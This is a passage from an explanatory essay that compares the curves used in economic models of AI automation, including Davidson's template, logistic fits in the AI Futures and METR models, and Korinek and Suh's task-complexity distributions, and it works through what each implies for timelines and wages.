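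A short formula shows how general the effect is. If L is the logarithm of the 20% level, then

log of the wake-up level = L − 0.33 × Δ

Each OOM added to the gap lowers the wake-up level by a third of an OOM if the 20% level stays the same. Wake-up can come earlier even when both the 20% and the 100% levels rise. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo preferred a T of 3 × 10^29 and a gap of 2 OOMs. If T rises to 10^33 and the gap to 5 OOMs, AI needs about three times as much effective compute to do 20% of tasks and over three thousand times as much to do all of them, but the compute needed for wake-up falls by almost two thirds.

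The reverse case is just as odd. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 and needs only one algorithmic trick to do the rest, so the gap is close to zero. The template then moves the easy tasks up towards 10^32 as well as bringing the hard ones close to it, which delays wake-up by about three years. A discovery that would matter only after AI had reached 20% would therefore delay the first signs of AI's economic importance.

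A critic who traced the problem to the code wrote a replacement table. It defines the 0%, 5% and 10% levels as fixed fractions of the 20% level, at 1%, 3.7% and 13.9% of its effective compute, so they no longer depend on the gap. The 50% level is a weighted average of the 20% and 100% levels, with a weight of about 0.5% on the latter. The critic chose these numbers to reproduce the original table at its default settings, and the two separate only when the user changes the gap:

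| Share of tasks AI can do | Both tables, T = 10^36, gap of 4 OOMs | Original table, T = 10^39, gap of 7 OOMs | Replacement, T = 10^39, gap of 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10^30 | 10^28.5 | 10^30 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |
| 6% (wake-up) | 10^30.7 | 10^29.7 | 10^30.7 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 | 10^36.7 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^39 |

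With the replacement table, making full automation harder does not change when wake-up occurs. Going from 20% to 100% automation then takes 11 years, compared with about 8.6 with the original table. The single algorithmic trick also leaves the timing of wake-up unchanged, and full automation arrives 3.4 years earlier than under the default settings. With the original table, it arrives only a little over one year earlier, because the later wake-up cancels much of the benefit.

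The replacement also has a fault, in how it sets the 50% level. The weighted average uses raw FLOP, so when the gap is 7 OOMs, T dominates the average even with a weight of 0.5%. The 50% level then rises with T and stays about 2.3 OOMs below it. All three extra OOMs fall between 20% and 50% automation, and the curve is as steep as before over the last half of tasks. This fits the belief that everything beyond the easy tasks needs a more compute-intensive kind of training, but not the belief that a few tasks at the very end are exceptionally hard.

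Narrow gaps cause the opposite distortion. With a gap of 1 OOM, the replacement puts the 50% level only 0.02 OOMs above the 20% level, so nearly a third of all tasks become automatable almost at once. Averaging the logarithms instead would avoid both problems. The original formula for the 50% level already does this, so the critic needed to change only the levels below 20%.

The critic meant to expose a hidden assumption more than to recommend a new table. Davidson's template stretches the curve on both sides of the 20% level together. He argues that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they should, other things equal, also be more bunched together below it. This makes sense when a user has changed their mind about how much tasks vary in general. For example, if they learn that difficulty is more spread out than they thought, they should expect some tasks to be easier and others harder.

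It is a poor reason when the new evidence concerns only one end of the curve. The resources used to train AlphaStar are no evidence of how soon AI could take over simple paperwork. With two inputs, a user can set two points, such as 20% and 100%, but has to accept where the template puts the others. A third input for the distance between 0% and 20% would let users express either belief. It would also have let Davidson enter his own best guess about that distance.

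### Moving the table to fit the AI of 2024

The table's starting point now looks too high. At the default settings, AI can't readily perform any cognitive task until effective compute reaches 10^30 FLOP. The 2025 update estimated that the best systems of late 2024 used about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms, and that this figure was growing about twelvefold a year. At that pace, it would be just over 10^29 at the end of 2026, and the original table would still put the share of automatable tasks at zero.

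The update therefore works backwards from what AI could already do. The estimate of 10^27 starts with Llama 3.1 405B, a language model for which Meta has published the number of parameters and the amount of training data. A standard formula multiplies the number of parameters by the number of words or word fragments in the training data and then by six, which gives roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Adjusting for algorithms becoming three times more efficient each year raises this to about 5 × 10^26. For OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the forecaster estimated the number of parameters roughly from the prices charged to customers, and got 10^27 and 5 × 10^26 respectively.

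The second ingredient is the share of AI research tasks that such systems could automate. The forecaster chose 2.5%, with a range of 1% to 10%, and acknowledged that the number is hard to support with evidence. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems from the evaluation group METR, the best systems of late 2024 scored about as well as human experts when both had around four hours. But people did much better with more time, and real research includes plenty of work unlike a four-hour engineering problem.

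Salaries give a rough check on the 1% figure. For a researcher who earns $500,000 a year, 1% of their work is worth about $400 a month, and the forecaster thought an AI company would probably pay at least that much for AI tools. This is better evidence for a number above zero than for 2.5% in particular, because a tool can be worth paying for if it makes a person faster without fully automating any task.

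The update places 2.5% task automation at 10^27 and about 6 OOMs between 1% and 100%, which puts T at 2 × 10^32, almost 4 OOMs below Davidson's best guess. This change alone moves full automation from 2040 to 2032. Also using the newer growth rates for compute and algorithms moves it to late 2028.

The new T is slightly inconsistent with the table. If T is 2 × 10^32 and the gap from 20% to 100% remains 4 OOMs, the 0% level is at 2 × 10^26, and AI with 10^27 effective FLOP can do 6% of tasks instead of 2.5%. Since 6% happens to be the wake-up level, investors in the simulation would already be waking up at the end of 2024. To get 2.5% at 10^27, T would have to be about 5 × 10^32. Effective compute growing twelvefold a year would cover the difference between the two values of T in less than five months, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

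The update also uses the share of research tasks to place a curve for the whole economy. Davidson assumes that research is easier to automate, so systems that could do 2.5% of research tasks could do less than 2.5% of all cognitive tasks. T for the whole economy should therefore be higher than the update's figure. Correcting the arithmetic would also raise T.

The gap affects T more than either correction does. The share chosen for 2024 has little effect because the range from 0% to 10% covers less than a fifth of the distance to full automation. Raising the share tenfold, from 1% to 10%, lowers T by only one OOM. But the 2.5% level is 10 units below T, so each OOM added to the gap raises T by 1.4 OOMs. In the update's conservative scenario, AI could do 1% of research tasks in 2024 and the distance from 1% to 100% is 8 OOMs, which puts T back at 10^35.

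With the threshold for 2.5% of tasks fixed at 10^27 effective FLOP, Davidson's plausible range of 1 to 8 OOMs for the gap gives values of T from 10^28.4 to 10^38.4. Knowing what AI could do in 2024 constrains the bottom of the table fairly well but leaves the top almost as uncertain as when Davidson wrote.

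## Logistic and other S-shaped curves

GATE's line spreads thresholds evenly across the gap, and Davidson's table places them most densely in the hardest half. An S-shaped automation curve puts most of them in the middle, with a few very easy tasks and a few very hard ones. Two recent models of AI research use the logistic curve, the S-curve with the simplest formula.

### Midpoint and steepness

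With x again standing for the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, the logistic is

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − m)))

The midpoint m is the point on the log axis where AI can do half of all tasks. The steepness k describes how tightly the thresholds cluster around m. AI can do 73% of tasks at 1/k OOMs above the midpoint and 27% at the same distance below it. The slope is k × f × (1 − f), which reaches its maximum of k/4 at the midpoint.

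Solving for x gives the effective compute needed for any share of tasks:

x = m + (1/k) × ln(f/(1 − f))

The ratio f/(1 − f) is the odds, the share of tasks AI can do divided by the share it can't. Each OOM of effective compute multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^k, everywhere on the curve. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises in a straight line, and two points are enough to fix it. If AI can do a share f₁ at x₁ and f₂ at x₂, then

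k = [ln(f₂/(1 − f₂)) − ln(f₁/(1 − f₁))] / (x₂ − x₁)

and putting either point into the inverse formula gives m.

To fit a logistic to Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs between 20% and full automation, we can count 99% as full, since a logistic never reaches 100%. The log odds rise from −1.39 at 20% to 4.60 at 99%. That is a rise of 5.98 over 4 OOMs, so k is about 1.5 per OOM. The midpoint is then about 0.9 OOMs above the 20% level. The curve is symmetrical about its midpoint, so AI reaches 80% after about 1.85 OOMs. A straight line from 20% to 100% over the same 4 OOMs would reach only 57% by that point.

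On this logistic, the share of tasks AI can automate rises from 20% to 80% in less than half the effective compute gap, and the last fifth of tasks takes the rest. The share rises by about 37 percentage points per OOM at the midpoint, but by only 1.5 points per OOM at 99%.

### Why thresholds might bunch in the middle

The usual argument for bunching is that many factors multiply together to make a task hard. These might include the number of steps, the background knowledge each step needs and the difficulty of checking the result. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the sum of many independent influences tends towards a normal distribution, so the thresholds are roughly log-normal. Most tasks end up in the middle because few are easy or hard in every respect.

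In *Lognormal Jobs*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines that computers need a particular level of computing power to replace people in each kind of job, and that these levels are log-normally distributed across jobs. Exponential growth in computing power would then displace workers at a roughly constant rate. An exactly constant rate would need a log-uniform distribution, but a bell curve is still at 61% of its peak height one standard deviation from the centre, so the rate would vary fairly little across the middle two thirds of jobs.

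In a book review for Reason, Hanson writes that computer prices have fallen dramatically for 70 years while the rate of job displacement has held fairly steady, which suggests that jobs differ greatly in the computing power they require. On a logistic, that would mean a low k. But a steady rate doesn't fit the lower part of a logistic well, because there each OOM multiplies the share of automated tasks by a nearly constant factor (about 4.5 if k is 1.5). Hanson's evidence therefore supports widely spread thresholds more than it supports an S-shape.

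The argument from many factors also fails if one factor outweighs the rest. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, the physical task takes about ten million times as much compute to run as the cognitive one. If training thresholds were split the same way, they would form two humps 7 OOMs apart, and a single logistic centred between the humps would rise fastest where there were no tasks to automate. Hanson similarly expects that jobs may clump along the axis, causing bursts and lulls in displacement.

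### Normal-based and lopsided curves

If thresholds are exactly log-normal, the automation curve is the cumulative normal distribution:

f(x) = Φ((x − μ)/s)

Here μ is the midpoint, s is the standard deviation of the thresholds in OOMs, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The logistic curve is similar but has slightly fatter tails.

Both are symmetrical, so the hard half of tasks mirrors the easy half. The Gompertz curve, f(x) = exp(−exp(−k(x − m))), is asymmetrical. It starts abruptly, is steepest at 37% and levels off slowly. Turning it upside down and back to front gives a curve that starts slowly, is steepest at 63% and finishes abruptly. The table shows how many OOMs above the 20% level each curve reaches various shares of tasks. All four S-curves rise from 20% to 99% over 4 OOMs.

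| Curve | 1% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Normal-based | −1.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Gompertz | −0.8 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Reversed Gompertz | −4.1 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Straight line to 100% | −0.95 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.75 | 4.0 |

The logistic and the normal-based curve are never more than 0.3 OOMs apart between 20% and 99%, so the choice between them matters little over that range. Whether the curve is symmetric matters much more. On a logistic curve with any k and m, the distance from 1% to 20% is a little over half the distance from 20% to 99%. Davidson thought the first distance was probably at least as large as the second, and only the reversed Gompertz, of the four S-curves, fits that view.

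With only two parameters, a logistic also shares the weakness of Davidson's template, because evidence about easy tasks changes the forecast for hard ones.

### Which models use an S-curve

The best-known example is the AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025. It models the work of a company developing AGI and uses a logistic curve to map log effective compute to the share of coding tasks that AI can automate. It treats research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, separately. The model has no automation curve for the wider economy, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes the model's translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

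The upper anchor for the curve is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. The December version estimated the effective compute needed for this AI by extrapolating METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of coding task that AI can complete, and set the curve to 100% at that level of compute. The lower anchor was an estimate of coding uplift, the factor by which AI was already multiplying the output of the company's programmers.

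The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed the inputs but mentioned no change to the form of the curve. The forecasters cut their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. Both changes bring the 100% point closer, which makes the curve steeper if the estimate of current uplift stays the same.

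In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the upper anchor. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses how fast coding uplift is growing and reads the Automated Coder level off the resulting curve. The website now shows capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of effective compute. The model treats the index as a linear rescaling of log effective compute, so the curve is still a logistic, with k in different units.

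METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a logistic in a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The logistic covers all of AI research and development, without separating coding from research taste. Its steepness parameter v uses natural logarithms, so k is 2.3 times v. METR assumes 1/v ranges from 1.5 to 4.2, so k ranges from about 1.5 down to 0.55 per OOM. The example based on Davidson's gap is at the steep end of that range. At the shallow end, going from 20% to 99% would take nearly 11 OOMs.

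METR chose the logistic partly because it is the simplest function that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Its upper tail also roughly matches the intuition that once AI can do more than half of the research, each further gain in capability should automate a constant fraction of what remains. With k at 1.5, one OOM automates 63% of the remaining tasks if it starts from the midpoint, and this figure rises towards 78% near the top. The intuition doesn't cover the lower half of the curve, so it would support a Gompertz curve equally well.

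### Estimating the steepness from uplift

METR's model also shows how the steepness could be estimated. It assumes that people move to the tasks AI can't do and that the automated tasks never hold them up. If AI can do half the tasks, everyone concentrates on the other half and output doubles. In general,

uplift = 1/(1 − f), so uplift − 1 = f/(1 − f)

The right-hand side is the odds, and a logistic curve multiplies the odds by a constant factor with every OOM of effective compute. The AI Futures Project also offers a three-parameter forecast in which uplift minus one grows exponentially over time. If effective compute grows steadily, this forecast is equivalent to a plain logistic automation curve under METR's assumptions.

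Any estimate of uplift's growth rate therefore implies a value for k. METR assumed that in early 2026 compute was growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency fivefold, so effective compute was growing thirteenfold, or about 1.1 OOMs a year. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that uplift minus one doubles every five months, which gives a k of 1.5.

Other estimates differ widely. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of two months, which implies a k of about 3.7. The AI Futures Project lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months because the AI model behind the later figure was ahead of the company's long-term trend, and this lowers k to 2.1. The surveys also aren't quite comparable, because the 1.25 is a median for people selected as heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the 4 is a geometric mean.

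METR made a lower estimate by assuming that the automated share of AI research rose from at most 20% at the start of 2025 to 37.5% a year later, while effective compute grew 45-fold. This gives a k of at least 0.5. However, the 37.5% came from an uplift figure of 1.6 that should have been 1.8, and correcting it raises the minimum k to 0.7.

These values of k, from 0.5 to 3.7, imply that going from 20% to 99% automation takes between 1.6 and about 11 OOMs of effective compute. Davidson's plausible range for his gap, 1 to 8 OOMs, was hardly wider. The estimates of k are also all based on a logistic curve, which assumes that automating the later tasks will be about as easy as automating the early ones.

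### Two S-curves that measure something else

New technologies often spread along an S-curve over time, because a few people adopt them early, most follow, and the rest adopt late. AEI's *The Economics of AI and the Impending Robot Takeover Part I* includes electricity and the tractor among its examples, both of which took decades to spread. An adoption curve shows the share of people or firms using a technology, so it could keep rising even if the technology never improved. Adoption curves are easy to confuse with automation curves because an automation curve that is logistic in log compute also looks logistic over calendar years if effective compute grows at a steady rate.

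The other curve comes from METR's work on time horizons. For each AI system, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success on a task to the time the task takes a skilled person. The curve slopes downwards because AI fails more often on longer tasks, and its steepness describes how quickly the system's reliability falls with task length. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%.

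This steepness can lower a system's horizon even when the system improves. Suppose a system succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of ten-hour tasks. A logistic curve through these two points gives a horizon of 26 hours. If the system improves to 95% on the one-hour tasks and stays at 60% on the ten-hour tasks, the fitted curve gets steeper and the horizon drops to 14 hours. Kokotajlo noted this flaw in the December 2025 announcement but guessed that it makes little difference in practice.

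The AI Futures Model contains both METR's logistic fits and a logistic automation curve. The fits produce time horizons, and the trend in those horizons can set the point where the automation curve reaches 100%. The curve's shape below that point is a separate assumption.

Converting a time horizon directly into a share of tasks requires knowing how work is distributed over task lengths. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) treats the automated share of AI research as the fraction of working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon. If task lengths were log-normal and each OOM of effective compute multiplied the horizon by a constant factor, this method would produce the normal-based S-curve. Tadepalli instead assumes that the share of work in tasks longer than a given length falls as a power of that length, so his curve has a long upper tail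 and no S-shape.

### Choosing where full automation begins

A logistic never reaches 100%, so the modeller has to choose what share of tasks counts as full automation. METR uses 99%. By the inverse formula, raising the cut-off from 95% to 99% adds 1.65/k OOMs to the requirement, which is 1.1 OOMs in the example based on Davidson's gap and as much as 3 OOMs at the shallow end of METR's range. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds another 2.3/k, or between 1.5 and 4.2 OOMs across the same range.

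The cut-off has a different effect if the modeller starts from a fixed gap. Calling 99.9% "full" while keeping it 4 OOMs above the 20% level squeezes the whole curve, and AI takes over the middling tasks sooner:

| What counts as full automation, 4 OOMs above the 20% level | k per OOM | OOMs from 20% to 50% | OOMs from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.08 | 1.28 | 2.56 |
| 99% | 1.50 | 0.93 | 1.85 |
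| 99.9% | 2.07 | 0.67 | 1.34 |
| 100%, on a logistic with a ceiling of 105% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 2.35 |

The last row follows the AI Futures Model, in which the logistic curve approaches a ceiling above 100% and full automation occurs when the curve crosses 100%. The AI Futures Project chose a ceiling above 100% because a ceiling of exactly 100% would always leave some important coding tasks that people do better than AI, which it considers unrealistic. METR deliberately left out full automation as a conservative assumption, and it calls the default ceiling of 105% somewhat arbitrary.

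Raising the ceiling above 100% lets the curve reach 100%, but it amounts to choosing a cut-off on the ordinary logistic. With a ceiling of 105%, the curve crosses 100% where an ordinary logistic with the same k and m is at 95.2%. With a ceiling of 101%, it crosses where the ordinary logistic is at 99%, which takes 1.6/k more OOMs of effective compute. When the time horizon fixes the 100% point, changing the ceiling only alters the path towards it. When the forecasters instead read the Automated Coder level off the curve, the ceiling helps determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs.

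The three-parameter forecast needs a cut-off too. Kokotajlo's median estimate is a coding uplift of 20 when an Automated Coder arrives, which corresponds to 95% of tasks under METR's assumptions. A 99% cut-off would require an uplift of 100, which would take another year to reach at his doubling time of five months.

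## Long tails, bounded tails and whether automation is ever complete

Choosing a cut-off on a logistic curve doesn't settle whether automation is ever complete, which is Korinek and Suh's main question. If human work includes a hardest task, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse. If there is always a harder task, people may have well-paid work forever, provided that machines don't advance to harder tasks too quickly.

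### Three distributions of complexity

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do every task whose complexity is below the automation index I. The index grows exponentially at a fixed rate g, much as computing power has, and the share of tasks below it takes one of three forms:

- unbounded: Φ(I) = 1 − I^(−λ)
- bounded: Φ(I) = 1 − (1 − log I / log I_max)^β
- mixed: a weighted average of the other two

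The unbounded form is a power law, or Pareto distribution, and λ describes how quickly tasks become rarer as complexity rises. In the bounded form, the hardest task has complexity I_max. Korinek and Suh set β to 1, which reduces the formula to log I / log I_max. This is linear in log compute, like the climb in GATE. A β above 1 would make the curve flatten before I_max, so automation can slow as it nears completion even when task complexity has an upper bound.

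### A constant fraction of what remains

The power law is easiest to understand through the share of tasks that machines can't do. If C is effective compute and C₀ is the level at which the first task becomes automatable, then

unautomated share = (C₀/C)^θ

where θ does the same job as λ. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the unautomated share by 10^(−θ), wherever on the curve this happens. With θ = 0.5 the factor is 0.32, so each OOM automates 68% of the remaining tasks. AI can do 90% of tasks after 2 OOMs and 99% after 4, and reaching 99.9% takes another 2.

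Those first four OOMs add 68, 22, 7 and 2 percentage points. The curve is steepest at the start, whereas Davidson's table gets steeper towards the end. A power law is therefore more plausible for the upper part of an automation curve than for all of it. Korinek and Suh's simulations start well up the curve, with 60.8% of tasks already automated, because they count all the tasks that capital does, not only those that AI does.

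Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, use the same rule with years in place of OOMs. Each year, a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do becomes automated. Their model contains no compute, but if effective compute grows steadily, a power law produces exactly this pattern:

yearly rate = 2.3 × θ × OOMs per year

The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. When compute grows by half an OOM per year, θ = 0.5 gives a rate of 0.58, so the unautomated share falls by 44% every year. If AI speeds up compute growth, that percentage rises.

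In their simulation, the automated share approaches 100%, yet growth settles at a steady rate instead of exploding or stopping. Capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off at about a third, so workers still earn about two thirds of income even as their share of tasks approaches zero.

This happens because the tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of one makes up poorly for doing less of another. Automated tasks become cheap, so spending shifts towards the tasks that still need people. A fixed workforce also concentrates on fewer tasks and gets more of each one done. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks (below 1 for complements) and the unautomated share falls at rate h, long-run growth is h/(1 − σ). With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces 2% annual growth.

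The result depends on strong conditions. Automation has to be the only kind of technical progress, which Aghion and colleagues consider too extreme. It also has to be slow relative to investment, or capital's share of income can rise to 100%. And it must never be complete. In this model, even at 99.99% automation, the few remaining human tasks can hold back output. Once machines can do every task, output is proportional to capital, and further technical progress makes the growth rate itself increase.

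### Output and wages in four scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate one unbounded scenario, two bounded ones and a mixture. The time limits in the bounded scenarios come from Geoffrey Hinton's May 2023 estimate that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Distribution | Unautomated share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Power law | Falls by 1% a year | Rise steadily |
| Baseline AGI | Bounded | Reaches zero in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
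| Aggressive AGI | Bounded | Reaches zero in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Mixture | Falls quickly, then slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Under business as usual, output grows by about 2% a year, and the share of tasks automated would take about 137 years to rise from 60.8% to 90%. In the AGI scenarios, growth eventually reaches 18% a year. This rate equals the productivity of capital (0.5) minus the discount rate (0.04) and depreciation (0.1), all divided by a risk-aversion parameter of 2. The shape of the curve affects only how soon the economy reaches that rate.

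Wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

capital per worker > Φ/(1 − Φ)

The simulations start with 4.6 units of capital per worker. Without further investment, once machines could do more than 82% of tasks, there would be too many workers for the remaining human tasks. Some would work on automated tasks as well, and a unit of labour would earn the same as a unit of capital. With these parameter values, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a drop of 64%.

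Investment raises the amount of capital per worker, which postpones the drop in wages and can also reverse it. In the bout-of-automation scenario, machines take over many tasks within a few years, but a long tail of tasks remains. Capital eventually becomes plentiful enough to make labour scarce again, and wages start growing in line with output.

These scenarios differ in speed as well as in whether there is a hardest task. In the first year, machines take over about 0.4% of all tasks under business as usual, 2% in the baseline AGI scenario and 8% in the aggressive one. So the comparison can't show how much of the early fall in wages is due to the bound. A bound guarantees that wages collapse eventually, but a fast enough power law also makes them collapse.

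### How thick the tail has to be

For a power law, Korinek and Suh derive long-run wage growth from the yearly rate at which the unautomated share falls. With their parameter values, wages grow at twice the rate of automation up to a rate of 9% a year, so faster automation helps workers in this range. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, capital accumulation can't keep up with automation, so wages fall to their floor and stay there, even though people can always do some tasks that machines can't.

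The 18% limit implies a limit on θ. If the automation index grows by half an OOM per year, θ can be at most 0.16, so each OOM automates at most 30% of the remaining tasks. The example's θ of 0.5 is more than three times this limit. If the index grows by 1.1 OOMs per year, METR's estimate of effective compute growth in early 2026, θ can be at most 0.07, and each OOM automates at most 15% of the remaining tasks.

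The same distribution of tasks can therefore make wages rise or collapse, depending on how fast compute grows. Korinek and Suh describe the condition for rising wages as a "sufficiently thick" tail in the March 2024 version of the paper, but as automation that proceeds "sufficiently slowly" in the abstract on the NBER website. The second wording is better because the condition applies to the product of λ and g, not to the tail alone.

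Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. Korinek and Suh add a fixed factor, such as land or minerals, that earns 10% of output, and rerun the business-as-usual scenario. Wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. The tail of human tasks is still infinite, but the fixed factor limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so automation still outpaces capital accumulation.

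### Which of the other curves have a tail

A logistic has the same kind of tail as a power law. Its slope divided by the unautomated share, 1 − f, is k × f, which approaches the constant k as f approaches 1. The corresponding exponent, θ = k/2.3, equals METR's steepness parameter v, so METR's range for v implies a θ between 0.24 and 0.67.

If thresholds are log-normal, the tail is also infinite, but it thins faster. Each OOM automates a larger fraction of the remaining tasks than the one before. A log-uniform curve stops at T, so it has no tail.

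The curves in the next table all start at 20%. After 4 OOMs, the log-uniform curve reaches 100% and the others reach 99%. The middle columns give the share of remaining tasks that the next OOM automates.

| Curve | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% | Starting at 99% | OOMs from 99% to 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 67% | 67% | 67% | 4.2 |
| Logistic | 63% | 76% | 77% | 3.1 |
| Log-normal | 57% | 81% | 91% | 1.8 |
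| Log-uniform | 40% | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |

The log-normal case shows that an infinite tail isn't enough to protect wages. If compute grows steadily, the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year keeps rising and eventually exceeds any fixed limit, including 18%. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages would then collapse just as they do when there is a hardest task.

A shallow enough logistic could protect wages, but METR's values of k make the curve too steep. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, they imply that the unautomated share eventually falls at a rate of 27% to 77% a year. METR chose these values for AI research, though, and the whole economy may have a thicker tail.

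### The argument for a hardest task

Korinek and Suh justify the bounded distribution by pointing out that the human brain has finite computational capabilities. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. People can do every task in the model.
2. A brain does the equivalent of a finite number of FLOP per second.
3. People have limited time, so no task takes more than a lifetime of this computation.
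4. Machines can do what brains do with a similar amount of computation.
5. If a task takes a limited amount of computation to perform, a limited amount is also enough to train a system that can perform it.

If all five hold, there is a finite T, which GATE simply assumes.

People can do every task on the curve by definition, because the curve measures shares of human work. Tasks that nobody can do therefore don't lengthen the tail. In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh give each worker a maximum level of complexity. If there is a finite level that no worker can exceed, all labour stops being scarce once machines reach it, even if harder tasks exist. If there is no such level, a shrinking minority of workers earn ever-higher wages and everyone else's wages end up at the floor.

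GATE uses 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain's speed, while Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites a range of 10^16 to 10^18. Over 80 years, these speeds add up to between roughly 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Whether a bound exists does not depend on which estimate is right.

The argument depends on the limit on people's time, which is easy to overlook. Even under a power law, each task needs only a finite amount of computation, but there is no hardest task because the list of tasks goes on forever. The argument needs one ceiling that covers all tasks, and a human lifetime provides it. Restrepo instead gets a ceiling by assuming that there are finitely many kinds of work.

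Restrepo assumes that the compute needed to replicate each kind of work eventually becomes finite, which is how he defines the arrival of AGI. He leaves open whether algorithms can make machines as efficient as the brain, and he separates knowing how to replicate work from having enough chips to do it. In his model, even a therapist's "human touch" takes a finite amount of compute to replicate, because he thinks enough computation could make up for whatever the machine lacks. This is less convincing for people who want their therapist to be human, however good the alternative is.

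The step from performing a task to training a system is the weakest. Korinek and Suh don't strictly need it, but Davidson and *GATE* do, since their thresholds are amounts of training compute. *GATE* cites Cotra's estimate that a person's brain does about 10^24 FLOP in the first 30 years of life. Davidson's best guess for T is a trillion times larger.

Experience also suggests that a lifetime of brain computation is a poor guide to T. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 50 times as much computation, and the resulting system couldn't do everything a 30-year-old can. One likely reason is that evolution has already shaped a child's brain to learn from little data. *GATE* treats the gap of 12 OOMs as a hint of how far algorithms might still improve, but the gap could also mean that training takes far more computation than the brain's activity suggests. We can learn from the brain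 that some physical system can do every human task, but not how much computation it takes to find one.

Even a sound argument that task difficulty is bounded would be little evidence about the shape of the curve below the bound. Suppose the tasks follow a power law with θ = 0.5 up to a hardest task 8 OOMs above C₀. AI can do 99.99% of tasks just before it reaches the bound, so over most of the range the curve is indistinguishable from one with an infinite tail. Korinek and Suh's straight line also requires the much stronger assumption that tasks are as common near the bound as anywhere else.

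A limit on compute could leave some tasks to people even if machines could do them in principle. By default, *GATE* caps computation at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, because of the heat that chips give off, and caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level. Together these caps allow about 2 × 10^42 effective FLOP a year, 16.6 OOMs more than the largest training run at the start of 2025. If one training run could use all of it, a power law with θ = 0.5 would leave people with about one in 200 million of the tasks that AI could not do in 2025, and one with θ = 0.1 would leave them with about 2%.

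### New tasks and work reserved for people

A bound on today's tasks might not hold for new ones. According to Aghion and colleagues, Acemoglu and Restrepo's model explains the stable income shares of the twentieth century by supposing that people invent new tasks as quickly as they automate old ones.

If Korinek and Suh are right that new jobs only recombine existing atomistic tasks, no new job can be harder than the hardest of those tasks. If new jobs also include new tasks, the effect on automation depends on how much effective compute those tasks require. AI can automate a new task immediately if it requires less than the current level, and later if it requires an amount between that level and T. Only a continuing supply of tasks above the old T would prevent automation from ever being complete.

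Korinek has since worked with a model that does include new tasks. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) define a reinstatement ratio, the number of new human tasks for each task that AI automates. They set it to 0.5 in a scenario of modest change, based on an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo, to 0.25 in one of substantial change and to zero in an extreme one. A ratio of 1 would keep the number of human tasks constant, so people lose tasks on balance in all three scenarios.

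Complete automation can't happen in that model for a different reason. The share of work that AI affects follows a logistic curve in calendar time, with a ceiling of 62.4%, the share of US workers in cognitive occupations. The affected share rises from 14% in mid-2026 to between 20% and 50% at the start of 2030, depending on the scenario. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why they don't extend the model past 2030. The ceiling therefore reflects the model's scope and isn't an estimate of where automation will stop.

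Society could also decide to keep some tasks for people. Korinek and Suh represent this with a second curve, Ψ, for the tasks that society chooses to automate, which can never be higher than Φ. In their baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would leave automation unrestricted until year 14 and then hold it back, so that wages kept growing instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first but would eventually give up almost everything it could have produced.

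Restrepo expects some work to stay human without any such policy. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from accessory work, which doesn't. His examples of possible accessory work include crafts, fine dining and academic economics. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, but some accessory work may never be worth the compute because plenty of people are already available to do it. The automation curve would be at 100% while people still had jobs. Their wages could not exceed the value of the compute needed to replace them, and labour's share of income would shrink towards zero as the economy grew.

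## Steps, where many tasks become automatable at once

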